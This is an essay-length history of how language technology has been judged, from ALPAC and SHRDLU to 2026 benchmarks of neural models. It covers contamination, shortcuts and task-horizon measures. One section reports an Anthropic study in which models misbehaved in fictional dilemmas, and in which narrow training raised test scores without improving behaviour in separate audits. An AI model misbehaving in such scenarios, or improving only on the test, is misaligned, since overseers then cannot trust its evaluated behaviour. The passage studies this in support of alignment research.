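By 1963 the American agencies that paid for machine translation research wanted advice on whether to continue. In 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Much of ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) concerns whether the government needed machine translation at all. The committee found that there were more translators than the available work required. One government service had 4,000 under contract and used only about 300 in an average month.

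ALPAC defined machine translation as turning a text into useful English without any human editing. By that definition, it concluded, nobody had yet achieved machine translation of general scientific text. It cited a study that compared people reading the output of the US Air Force's system with people reading human translations of the same Russian documents:

| Compared with human translation | Unedited output | Output edited by a person |
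|---|---|---|
| Physics: accuracy | 10% lower | 3% lower |
| Physics: reading speed | 21% slower | 11% slower |
| Physics: comprehension | 29% lower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences: accuracy | 16% lower | 5% lower |
| Earth sciences: reading speed | 21% slower | 11% slower |
| Earth sciences: comprehension | 25% lower | 23% lower |

Readers of the unedited machine translations missed a good deal but still understood much of the text. Editing helped, but it made the process expensive. The Air Force paid $36 per 1,000 Russian words for edited machine translations, while contract translators charged $33.

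ALPAC also printed four systems' translations of an article on space biology. The Air Force system translated the Russian for "cells of different tissues" as "cages of different fabrics", because the Russian word for "cell" also means "cage" and the word for "tissue" also means "fabric". Another system translated the Russian for "guinea pigs" as "maritime piglets". A third often printed several translations side by side, such as "onion/bow", instead of choosing one. A dictionary large enough for all of science included word senses that a dictionary for a small subject could leave out.

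The committee compared these samples with simple sentences from the 1954 experiment, which read much better, and called the early results "deceptively encouraging". Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, calls the comparison unfair. Georgetown and IBM had built the 1954 program to translate exactly those sentences, whereas two of the later systems were still prototypes, and nobody had updated their dictionaries for the article. He is right that the comparison does not measure progress between 1954 and 1964, but it does show how much harder translation became when the builders no longer chose the text.

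ALPAC's explanation came partly from Victor Yngve, who led the translation project at MIT. He had written in 1964 that the work had reached "a semantic barrier", and that a machine would need to understand a text to translate it adequately. In a statement published with the report, Pierce wrote that work with "miniature models of language" had been "seriously deceptive in the past", and that researchers could tackle the real problems only by using large enough grammars, dictionaries and collections of text. He recommended spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on such research. Two years later, Winograd began work on SHRDLU, itself a miniature model.

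### What ALPAC left out

Josselson (1971), who worked on machine translation at Wayne State University, collected the objections to ALPAC's report. One critic, Friedrich Krollmann, ran a West German military translation service whose computer-made glossaries ALPAC had praised. He pointed out that only six of the report's 124 pages covered the state of machine translation, and that ALPAC had judged it on output from 1964 when better output was available. He also argued that machine and human translation could have different purposes, since a reader may need only the essential information. A Soviet review suggested that ALPAC's findings might suit American conditions but not Soviet ones. Zbigniew Pankowicz, who worked at an Air Force research centre, accused ALPAC of concealing favourable data and dissenting statements.

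Some evidence supports Krollmann's point about purpose. The National Physical Laboratory in England asked 34 people to rate unedited translations of 19 Russian papers. In Josselson's paraphrase, most of the raters thought the translations were "mostly good enough, with a few obscurities". A physicist deciding whether a paper matters may be able to tolerate a few mistranslated words, such as "cages" and "fabrics".

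Josselson and Pankowicz both had a professional interest in translation research, so they were hardly neutral. But two members of ALPAC had once worked on machine translation and, according to Hutchins, had become disillusioned with it. The committee considered only the needs of American scientists and government agencies, mainly for translations from Russian. A company selling goods in several countries might have valued machine translation differently.

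ALPAC's best-known figure, $20 million of government spending over ten years, is also doubtful. Hutchins found that the total included computer equipment, loosely related linguistic research and the cost of the committee. He estimates that $12 million to $13 million went to American research on machine translation.

People usually blame ALPAC for ending that research in the United States. Hutchins agrees that substantial funding stopped for about twenty years, but some of the largest projects had already ended. Georgetown received no money after 1963, and Harvard's project closed in 1964. Work at Wayne State and the University of Texas continued into the 1970s. The loss of funding is poor evidence about the technology, since some projects stopped before ALPAC reported and others may have stopped because sponsors accepted its view of what the government needed.

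### Two months in 1972

Britain's Science Research Council commissioned Lighthill's survey when it was receiving more and more applications for AI research and researchers at Edinburgh wanted an American computer. Lighthill spent two months reading and consulted about fifty people, including Winograd, Minsky and McCarthy. He warned that the result was a "highly personal view".

Lighthill divided artificial intelligence into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, which included machine translation, where he found progress "very disappointing". Category C was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system. Category B was work meant to connect the other two, especially building robots. He thought it had disappointed people even more, and doubted there were good reasons to do it. He made an exception for SHRDLU, which Wilks describes as one of the few hopeful signs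 Lighthill saw in the field.

Lighthill's exception for SHRDLU shows how much he relied on reputation. He ran no programs and counted no errors, and nobody had published a test of SHRDLU with outside users. His praise therefore adds little to the evidence from the dialogue itself, and his disappointment with the other programs does not show what was wrong with them.

The council published the report with a reply by the psychologist Stuart Sutherland and comments by three other scientists. In June 1973 the BBC filmed a debate in which Lighthill faced Donald Michie of Edinburgh, the psychologist Richard Gregory, and McCarthy. McCarthy complained that Lighthill named many researchers but no specific papers, which made his criticisms hard to check. He also thought the three categories left out the main scientific aim of AI, which was to study problem solving apart from any application and from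 how brains do it.

Confidence in British AI stayed low for almost a decade, and the next major programme grew out of a meeting in September 1982. Research continued in the meantime, but with less support. The slow progress of those years is therefore hard to use as proof that Lighthill was right, because his report may have helped cause it.

### Warnings at the time

Some of the clearest warnings came from people who built language programs. Robert Simmons, who also surveyed other people's question-answering systems, warned around 1970, before SHRDLU became famous, that much larger dictionaries and grammars might require entirely different methods. He had written in 1966 that computers could not predict meaning, and Locke, in *Machine Translation* (1975), thought this was still true.

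In 1973, when SHRDLU's reputation was at its height, Winograd published a list of its basic shortcomings, including that its parser controlled everything else and that it did not treat conversation as communication between two intelligent people. SHRDLU tended to assume that a pronoun referred to the main subject of the previous sentence. Winograd explained that this usually works because people tend to stay on the same subject. A human listener can also consider what the speaker is trying to say, as in his example of a dropped Coke bottle. He compared rules like SHRDLU's to a set of unrelated formulas that roughly reproduce a complex system's behaviour. Adding more formulas might improve the match without explaining the behaviour.

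Winograd's testimony is valuable because he had little to gain from criticising a program that almost everyone admired. He also gave it before others had exposed the program's failure, so it could not have been an excuse. But he had not tested his diagnosis by enlarging the program.

In lectures in Tokyo in March 1974, Winograd described current research as "much more fragmented" than the work that had produced SHRDLU and LUNAR. Most researchers were now building components, which they hoped to combine later, rather than complete systems. He thought the main problem was how to represent knowledge, and devoted one of the lectures to ideas for a new way to do it.

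### Falling out of love with SHRDLU

Wilks was uneasy about how quickly the field was leaving SHRDLU behind. Winograd had dropped it by December 1974, but Wilks wrote that nobody had shown "in any generally acceptable way" that it was fundamentally wrong. He blamed fashion, quoting a cynical American professor who said that AI had an affair with someone's work every year or two, and that there were no more reasons for falling out of love than for falling in.

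Wilks overstated this a little, since Winograd had given reasons in print. But Wilks noted that Winograd had not tried, "in any straightforward sense", to extend the program. Winograd concluded that SHRDLU would not scale and went on to something else. The usual story that it failed to scale wrongly suggests that someone tried to enlarge it and it broke down. Winograd may well have been right, and Petrick's questions about new sentences support him. But without a larger version, nobody could find out whether the first serious obstacle would be the grammar, the search or the missing knowledge.

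Wilks had his own approach to language, so he had a stake in how Winograd's was judged. But his complaint is more credible because it defended a rival's program from neglect.

### How Winograd's explanation changed

Winograd's later accounts went well beyond his 1973 list. In a 1980 paper, "What Does It Mean to Understand Language?", he reviewed his own work and questioned whether understanding a sentence consists of building a representation of its meaning. He now wanted to start from what people do with language when they deal with each other. In 1986 he and Flores developed this into their argument about commitment.

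In a 1991 interview for the Charles Babbage Institute, a centre for the history of computing, Terry Winograd said he had worked through SHRDLU's famous dialogue very carefully, line by line. He said the program would probably have answered a new question if it was close enough to one in the dialogue, but he had never tried to make it good enough for someone else to use. The pressure was to produce a demonstration, and he thought AI had suffered from this because it led to "Potemkin villages" that looked good from the front but had too little behind them.

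In another interview years later, he said that successful communication depends on real intelligence in the listener. Since computers lacked it, he had come to think there were often better ways to communicate with them than in ordinary language. By then he had worked for many years on how people use computers.

These accounts are compatible but differ in emphasis. The first concerns the program's design, the second the theory behind it, and the third the incentives of the people who built such programs. None of the later ones rests on a new test of SHRDLU. The philosophical explanation deserves some caution, because someone who has changed careers may naturally remember the old work as leading towards the new. Winograd's account of how he prepared the dialogue is more reliable, because he was describing something he had done himself, it did him no credit, and it agrees with what he told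 Petrick in 1976. It also shows how far the finished program fell short of the standard he had set in his thesis, that it should work for strangers.

### Forecasts and what happened

Forecasts have one advantage over memories, which is that nobody can adjust them afterwards.

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Dostert, 1954: computers may translate important kinds of text within three to five years | In 1962 Georgetown's output still needed human editors |
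| Yngve, quoted by ALPAC: fully automatic translation will be feasible some day, but nobody can say when | Correct; it took about half a century for general text |
| ALPAC, 1966: no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation | Correct for general text, but some specialists already found unedited output useful |
| Lighthill, 1972: general systems with a large body of knowledge are unrealistic in the 20th century | Correct |
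| Ovum, 1985: English will be a standard way to query databases by 1987 | Wrong |

The optimists in this table had a product to sell or a project to fund. The technology company Itek opened an automatic translation centre in New York, which closed after a few months. But money does not explain all the optimism. According to a Soviet survey quoted by Josselson, many researchers sincerely but mistakenly believed that they had solved translation in principle and that a large enough engineering effort would finish the job.

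The sceptics' forecasts were more accurate, at least when limited to the next few decades, but that does not prove their reasons correct. Lighthill's forecast would have come true whether the obstacle was combinatorial explosion, slow computers or a shortage of money. Yngve's forecast had no date, so it could hardly have been proved wrong.

Five well-known forecasts are also too few to show whose judgement to trust, and people tend to remember forecasts that were spectacularly right or wrong. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when AI would reach human level and found that experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts and like earlier predictions that had already failed. Their study covered AI in general, but it is a good reason not to give a builder's timetable much weight merely because the builder knows the program well.

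## Tests of neural language models

Researchers can judge a neural language model by putting thousands of new questions to it and counting the errors, without having to trust its builders' forecasts. Nobody tested SHRDLU or Cyc this way. By late 2026, neural models had done well at working out what pronouns refer to and choosing between senses of a word, two problems that had held symbolic programs back. They had also largely caught up at planning moves with blocks, a task symbolic programs had always done well. It is harder to tell how far success on one test carries over to other wordings, subjects and uses.

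### Winograd schemas

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense based on an example from Winograd's work: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" means the councilmen. Replacing "feared" with "advocated" makes "they" mean the demonstrators. Because the grammar is the same in both sentences, a reader seems to need some knowledge of why a council might refuse a permit. Levesque called such a pair of sentences a Winograd schema.

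*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) explains the rules for writing a Winograd schema. The sentences come in pairs to defeat simple tricks. A program that always picks the most recently mentioned noun, for example, will get one sentence right and the other wrong, and score 50%. The rules also exclude pairs that a program could solve from the meaning of a single word. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" is too easy, since pills cannot be pregnant. The answer also must not depend on words that often occur together, such as "racecar" and "fast".

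Ernest Davis wrote most of the schemas by hand, at about three an hour. Researchers usually report scores on a set of 273 sentences, and people get about 95% of them right.

The test was first run as a competition in 2016. Its opening round used 60 pronoun questions that did not come in pairs. Six systems entered, and the best scored 58%. Most of the others relied on stored knowledge, but their builders had included only what the published examples required, and they did no better than chance on new questions. Tennant had found the same mistake in the 1970s, when researchers judged programs by sentences the programs already handled.

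Neural language models then improved quickly. One scored 72.5% on the 273 sentences in May 2019. In November, another scored 90.1% after training on WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000 similar questions written by people paid online. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 88% without any special training on such questions.

### Whether the schemas measured common sense

Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, doubted that these scores reflected common sense. One model got 89.7% of the sentences right, but its score fell to 79.4% when they gave it credit only for pairs in which it got both twin sentences right.

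The two figures are consistent with 28 errors among 136 pairs, with no two errors in the same pair. Since the two sentences in a pair have opposite answers, a model that gets only one of them right has picked the same noun both times. In about a fifth of the pairs, then, changing the crucial word did not change the model's answer.

Elazar's group also tested the model on sentences with most of the words removed. One schema concerns a trophy that does not fit into a suitcase "because it is too large". Nobody can tell what "it" refers to from those last words alone. The model still got 64.9% of such fragments right, where guessing would give 50%. Some sentences evidently contained clues that their writers had missed. These clues explain part of the model's success, but a model that relied only on them would not have reached 90%.

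Elazar and colleagues concluded that much of the ability came from training on WinoGrande, because the models they tested without that training performed at chance. GPT-3's score is a good reason to doubt that this was true of larger models, although its training text included some of the test questions.

Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who had helped create the test, came to agree with the sceptics. With Kocijan and colleagues, they wrote that the test was natural for people and easy to mark, but not an adequate measure of common sense. They had assumed that because people use common sense to resolve these pronouns, a machine would have to use it too. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that engineers would find clever techniques for this one kind of question without solving the problem of understanding.

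The schemas also cover only part of the problem of reference, because their pronouns always refer to something already named. In "I went to the hospital but they sent me home", "they" refers to people who have not been mentioned.

If schemas were simply the hardest pronouns, a system that did well on them should do at least as well on ordinary ones. Porada and Cheung (2024), in *Solving the Challenge Set without Solving the Task*, checked this by comparing Llama 3.1 70B, a general language model from Meta, with Maverick, a neural system trained specifically to resolve references:

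| Source of the pronouns | Llama 3.1 70B | Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Winograd schemas | 82% | 71% |
| OntoGUM, a mixture of everyday kinds of text | 84% | 90% |
| PreCo, passages from English exams | 88% | 94% |

The general model did better on the schemas and worse on ordinary text. It still had some success on ordinary text, so its ability was not limited to schemas. But anyone who used the schema scores to choose a system for a novel or a news report would have chosen the wrong one.

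### References and word senses in ordinary text

An annual competition tests reference resolution on whole documents. Systems must find and group the expressions that refer to the same thing, such as "Beethoven", "the German composer" and "he". The 2026 competition covered 19 languages and included long extracts from novels, where thousands of words may separate the first and last mentions of a character.

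In *Findings of the Fifth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution*, Novák, Konopík and colleagues (2026) report that the best specialised system scored 77.1 out of 100. The best general language model, after further training on the task, scored 74.3. The gap had been 13 points a year earlier. Both kinds of system are neural. The only non-neural entry, which relied heavily on hand-chosen clues, scored 35.2.

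One team gave Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, instructions and a few examples but no further training. It scored 46.2, below the organisers' simple neural baseline of 54.5. This score does not show that the model could not follow a story, because a system can group the right expressions and still lose marks for breaking the conventions about which expressions count. Parsers once lost marks in a similar way for treating commas differently. Novák and colleagues found that such conventions strongly affected the scores for pronouns that a language leaves out.

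"They" can mean a group, an unspecified person, as in "any expert knows their limits", or one particular person. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) asked 73 people and more than 40 configurations of language models to sort 174 real uses from Reddit into these three categories. The best model, Kimi K3, got 94.5% right. A majority vote of the people got 86.2%, and the best individual participant got 95.7%.

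GPT-3 had done poorly when Hartmann tried a similar task in 2022, so this is a large improvement, and the text was informal and not written as a test. The comparison with people needs care because the correct answers were a linguist's classifications, and a student can understand a comment while putting "they" in the wrong category. Hartmann also left out uses that remained ambiguous in context, so the study cannot show whether a model would ask for clarification when it needs to, as SHRDLU did when the user mentioned a pyramid and there were three.

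*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) compares 57 models on choosing word senses, the difficulty in Bar-Hillel's sentence about the box and the pen. It finds no reliable difference between the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Errors in the human-made answer key now make further progress hard to measure.

In early 2026, language models still got many trick questions about common sense wrong. *BrainBench* (2026) groups such questions by the kind of mistake they invite. On questions whose answers depended on an unstated physical constraint, the models averaged 40%, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 73%. Newer models have since replaced Opus 4.6. People wrote the questions to trick models, so the low scores do not imply that models were wrong this often in ordinary use.

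### Blocks with the wrong names

SHRDLU could plan how to rearrange its blocks, and later symbolic planning programs could solve much larger problems of this kind. PlanBench, which Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues published in 2023, tests whether language models can also plan such rearrangements. The model reads a description of some blocks, a goal and a few rules, such as that it may hold only one block at a time and cannot pick up a block that has another on top.

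Suppose block C is on block A, block B is on the table, and the goal is to have A on B. A correct plan is:

```
unstack C from A
put down C
pick up A
stack A on B
```

A program checks every step of each plan, so a plan that sounds sensible but contains an illegal move fails. In 2023, GPT-4 solved about a third of the blocks problems.

PlanBench also has a "mystery" version, with the same rules but unrelated words. "Pick up" becomes "attack", and "A is on top of B" becomes "A craves B". A symbolic planner would do equally well on both versions, because it treats the names as labels. A language model trained on many descriptions of people picking things up may depend on the usual meanings of the words.

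Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, gave both versions of 300 four-block problems to several models:

| Model | Ordinary words | Replaced words |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 38% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40% | 2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 18% |
| QwQ-32B | 96% | 35% |

QwQ-32B is a reasoning model, trained to write out its working at length before it answers. It wrote more than four times as much on the mystery problems as on the ordinary ones.

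QwQ's accuracy ranged from 5% to 47% across 15 sets of replacement words. It did worst when the words suggested a different coherent activity, such as gardening or a court case, and better when they had little to do with each other. People might also find rules about attacking and craving confusing, but the choice of words would not affect a symbolic planner.

QwQ recognised the problem as the blocks world even in the set that should have been the purest test of the rules, where the replacement words were random strings of letters. It translated the strings back into the usual terms and solved the problem with much less working. Kharlapenko and colleagues suspect that QwQ's training data included a similar version.

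As QwQ worked, its internal representations of the words that stood for "pick up" in different vocabularies became more alike. When the researchers copied representations from late in successful solutions into an early stage of new ones, accuracy rose by up to ten percentage points. These results are good evidence that the model was partly working out what each word did under the rules, and that doing so helped it solve the problems.

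The models in the table were at least about a year old when the study appeared, and newer reasoning models had already done better on harder problems. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp reported in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* that OpenAI's GPT-5 was competitive with LAMA, a well-known symbolic planner, on problems from a planning competition. Disguising the names still lowered GPT-5's score, but by less than in earlier models, so dependence on familiar words decreased as models improved.

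Replacing the words is a good test of whether a model can apply rules without help from familiar meanings. It cannot show whether the model could handle a real playroom, because the prompt still includes every rule and every object's position.

### Shortcuts and new combinations

A model can also score well by using a rule of thumb that happens to work on most of the test. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen tested for this in models that decide whether one sentence implies another. They trained BERT, a Google language model, on a standard collection of sentence pairs, and it correctly judged about 84% of new pairs from the same collection.

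In that collection, a sentence that contained all the words of another usually implied it. The researchers therefore wrote a new test, HANS, in which this was true only half the time. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" contains all the words of "The doctor paid the actor" but does not imply it. BERT usually answered that the first sentence implied the second. When word overlap gave the wrong answer, BERT did far worse than guessing.

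New questions drawn from the original collection could not have exposed this, because they contained the same clue. The researchers had to suspect a particular shortcut and write sentences on which it would fail. A good HANS score therefore rules out the shortcuts that HANS covers, but not those nobody has thought of.

A later experiment showed that an ordinary score can easily hide such differences. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020), in *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together*, trained 100 copies of BERT on the same data, varying only random details of the training. All the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. But when the researchers swapped the people in a sentence, so that a doctor visiting a lawyer became a lawyer visiting a doctor, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

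Larger models relied on these shortcuts less. In *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* (2022), Si and colleagues gave GPT-3 a few examples in its instructions instead of training it on the whole collection. It lost much less accuracy on HANS than smaller models trained on the collection. One likely reason is that a few examples give a model little chance to learn the collection's peculiarities.

In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2018) tested whether neural networks could use a known word in combinations they had not seen. Symbolic programs do this easily. SHRDLU, for example, could use "steeple" in new commands as soon as the user had defined it. Lake and Baroni used a small artificial language called SCAN, in which "walk twice" means WALK WALK. They taught the networks the command "jump" on its own, along with many combinations of other verbs, and then tested them on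 commands such as "jump twice".

The best network got only about 1% of test commands right when they used "jump" in combinations missing from the training set. The same kind of network got more than 99% of randomly chosen test commands right, because the training set then contained "jump" in many combinations. A network can therefore succeed on random new examples without being able to combine known parts in new ways.

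These were small networks trained only on SCAN. In 2022, Zhou and colleagues tested a GPT-3 model trained on a great deal of text and computer code. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, they had the model break a long command into shorter ones and build up the answer from those. With 14 examples, the model got at least 99% of the commands right, even on a test with commands longer than those in the original training set. With another step-by-step prompting method, it got only 16% right.

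This shows that a neural network can follow the rules of SCAN, but it does not repeat the original experiment. Lake and Baroni knew exactly which combinations their networks had seen. The GPT-3 model's training text included mentions of jumping and of doing things twice, and may have included SCAN itself. It is hard to be sure that any combination of ordinary words is new to a model trained on much of the internet. People had also given the model instructions for dividing up the commands.

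In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) review studies of models' internal workings and argue that simple word patterns and more general mechanisms coexist in the same model. A shortcut on one task is therefore poor evidence of how a model does other tasks.

### Familiar questions and adapted setups

Contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in a model's training data, can inflate any of these results. Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) note in *WinoWhat* that one widely used collection of training text contains 58.2% of the original Winograd schemas. To measure the effect of contamination, they reworded 100 of the schemas, along with 100 WinoGrande sentences whose answers had never been published.

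Meta's Llama 2 70B fell from 88% to 66% on the schemas and from 79% to 70% on the WinoGrande sentences. Memorisation would explain the larger fall on the familiar schemas. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because the model also did worse on reworded sentences that it had probably never seen.

The scoring method may also explain part of the result. For a sentence such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because ___ is too large," the usual method fills the blank with each noun in turn and compares the probabilities the model assigns to the words that follow. The reworded sentences ended with the blank, so Gevers and colleagues compared the probabilities of the nouns themselves. They thought this was a better measure, but because the rewording and the scoring changed together, their experiment cannot separate the two effects.

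Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, found a similar sensitivity when models judged which events are plausible, another task that involves common sense. The models did well on standard tests but often failed after slight changes that should not confuse a person. These results, like those of Gevers and colleagues, mostly concern models older than the best ones of 2026.

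Contamination can eventually make a test useless for comparing new models. SWE-bench Verified, for a time one of the main tests of programming ability, requires a model to fix real faults in published software and then runs automatic checks on the repair. According to *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI decided in February 2026 that the test had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the checks OpenAI examined rejected correct repairs.

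These two faults push scores in opposite directions. A model that has memorized published repairs scores too high, while one that produces different but correct repairs may score too low. Memorizing the exact published repair also avoids the second fault, since the checks are certain to accept it. A higher score could therefore come from better programming or more memorization, and readers cannot tell which from the score alone.

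Even when a test uses unfamiliar problems, its results can depend heavily on how people run it. ARC-AGI-3 presents small interactive puzzles without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that people could solve all of the test's environments when it launched in March 2026, but leading models scored under 1%.

By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, a result that ARC Prize verified. On the standard setup, it scored 70.3%. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, quotes both results in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026), he reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

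Astra's 100% score shows that the model can solve these puzzles with suitable support. Its standard score of 70.3% is a better guide to how it performs with a setup that nobody has adjusted for it, and to how it compares with Fable 5.2. Similarly, Bobrow's STUDENT could solve many textbook problems only after he had reworded them. Astra's standard score was still very high, though, and leading models' scores had risen from almost zero in eight months.

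### Work without an answer key

People who take a language exam already use language every day, so examiners can assume much that the exam does not test. *Dialogue Games for Benchmarking Language Understanding* points out that computer programs lack this background, and argues that researchers should also test them in activities where language serves some purpose, such as real work.

Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and staff graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports that none of the models met the standard Epoch expects of employees on any of the tasks. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two were roughly equal on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

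An average of 82% with no task up to standard suggests that the work was mostly usable but always needed fixing. The failures also differed from those of symbolic programs. PLANES misread questions because it lacked a phrase or could not represent a list of dates. The models in Epoch's study produced relevant research, but they reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

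Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Epoch is only one employer and graded against its own standard, so its results do not give a success rate for office work in general. But the 17-point gap between two models with similar benchmark scores is a good reason not to use such scores to predict performance on a particular job.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they take skilled people. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours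 on a newer, harder set of tasks.

This is strong evidence that models can work coherently through a long task. A 27-hour programming task involves many decisions, and an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. STUDENT and SHRDLU attempted nothing comparable. But a horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds only half the time. If failures were independent, a model would complete three such tasks in a row only about one time in eight.

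Task length also does not measure breadth. METR's tasks are mostly about software, and the 27-hour figure comes from tasks whose answers a computer or a person can check. On the coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested. METR found that models were also improving on work that is hard to score, but it could measure that progress less precisely. These results are compatible with Epoch's, because a model can complete a long, well-defined programming task and still write a research report that misses the main point.

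### Training that improves only the test

Behaviours that developers train into a model, like abilities, can fail to carry over to new situations. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic examined this in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), using older Claude models. In one test, they gave a model fictional dilemmas in which it might misbehave.

The obvious remedy was to train the model on cases much like those in the test. This taught it how to act in one kind of story, so its test score improved but its behaviour in separate audits, which used other situations, did not.

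The researchers then trained a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas and had to decide for themselves what to do. These examples were less like the test, but training on them cut the model's misbehaviour on the test to about zero. It also helped to train models on stories about AIs behaving well, and on documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should act and why.

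One plausible explanation is that a model has to work with reasons to give advice, and reasons apply to many situations, whereas it can copy examples of correct behaviour in one kind of scene without them. The experiment does not prove this, since the sets of training examples also differed in other ways. But some of the training carried over to situations that looked quite different, which shows that narrowness depended on what the models learned from. The researchers could not have identified which training would carry over from the fictional dilemmas alone, because training on similar cases also improved that score. They needed the separate audits to find that training on similar cases had changed little else.

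## Arguments from this history to deep learning

Critics of deep learning cite SHRDLU and Cyc as warnings, while many of its defenders cite them as examples of problems that neural networks avoid. Which side is right depends on why the old programs stalled and whether the same cause limits deep learning.

### The monkey in the tree

Bar-Hillel coined the term "first-step fallacy", and Dreyfus used it against AI researchers. The fallacy is to treat any improvement in a program, however trivial, as progress along a single line that ends in general intelligence. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree "was making progress towards landing on the moon".

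Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, applied the idea to deep learning in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). Her case runs roughly like this:

1. A program does something impressive in a narrow area.
2. People conclude that general intelligence is now much closer.
3. The hard part is common sense, which people overlook because they use it without effort.
4. Progress stalls, and enthusiasm and funding disappear until the next impressive program.

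Mitchell blamed some of the overconfidence on misleading names. Drew McDermott had suggested that researchers who call a procedure UNDERSTAND rename it G0034 and see whether they can still convince anyone that it understands. Mitchell saw the same problem in test names such as "General Language Understanding Evaluation". When a model beat the human score on such a test, headlines announced that computers understood language better than people, although the model might have relied on shortcuts.

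Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued in an online discussion of *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) that GPT-3 was a step towards general intelligence because it could pick up a new task from a few examples. This is a good answer to the comparison with the monkey, which fits best when each advance requires a new method. Charniak had to redesign STUDENT's approach just to get from algebra to calculus. GPT-3's successors could do far more with the same basic method, though they added new kinds of training.

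Some early successes did lead to further progress, so we can't predict whether a success will do so only from the fact that it is early and narrow. Dostert was wrong to compare the 1954 translation demonstration to the Wright brothers' flights, but those flights were a real first step.

Some of Mitchell's examples have held up better than others. In 2021 she listed conversational companions among the long-promised technologies that had proved much harder to build than people expected, and OpenAI released ChatGPT the following year. She also expected the cycle of enthusiasm and disappointment to continue, and it still may. But a fall in funding would be weak evidence about the technology, as it was after ALPAC's report.

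### Were SHRDLU's admirers foolish?

Stuart Armstrong argues in *SHRDLU, understanding, anthropomorphisation and hindsight bias* that the people who expected too much of SHRDLU had not simply been careless. Outsiders who read the dialogue could easily suppose that the program was far more complex than it was. Researchers knew how simple it was, and concluded that understanding must be less complicated than people had thought.

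Armstrong considers this a reasonable belief for the time. He thinks people now deny that SHRDLU understood anything mainly because its approach later failed on wider subjects. If symbolic programs had later succeeded, people would probably remember SHRDLU as an early program that understood. One commenter replied that SHRDLU did understand, because it had an accurate model of its world, and that the only problem was that nobody could extend the model to a more complicated world.

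Armstrong is right that the conclusion was reasonable, but the researchers could have done more to check it. Pierce had warned in 1966 about miniature models of language. SHRDLU's admirers could have asked a few strangers to type sentences using its 200 words, but nobody published such a test.

Engineers train language models mainly to guess missing words, so the models' abilities may similarly suggest that understanding is mostly good guessing. That may turn out to be true, but Armstrong advises remembering how convincing earlier predictions about AI seemed to sensible people who had good reasons for them.

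### What Marcus and Mitchell say now

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has concentrated on the claim that making models bigger will be enough. In 2020 OpenAI researchers reported that a model's error in predicting the next word falls in a regular way as the model grows. If N is the number of adjustable numbers in the network, and data and training are not the limit, then:

```
prediction error  ∝  N^(−0.076)
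```

Making the network ten times larger reduces the error by about 16%, because 10^(−0.076) is about 0.84. Similar equations hold for the amount of data and computing power.

In Fortune (2025), Marcus repeated an objection he had first published in March 2022 in "Deep learning is hitting a wall". He argued that the measures that improved with model size had not captured comprehension. He is right that this equation concerns predicting words, and it has no term for whether a model can follow the story about Jack's second kite.

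But researchers have since measured much more than word prediction. METR's figures for completed tasks rose steeply between 2025 and 2026, so progress did not stall at the point the title of his article suggested. Marcus can reply that size alone did not produce those gains, since developers also gave models tools and new kinds of training. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (2026), Belle and Marcus still argue against the view that "scaling is all you need" and recommend combining neural networks with symbolic methods.

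In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), Mitchell accepts that AI systems can greatly assist or even replace human intelligence in some areas, but she criticizes their abilities as "jagged". A person's skill at one task is a fairly good guide to their skill at similar tasks, whereas a model may do very well on one problem and fail on another that looks almost the same.

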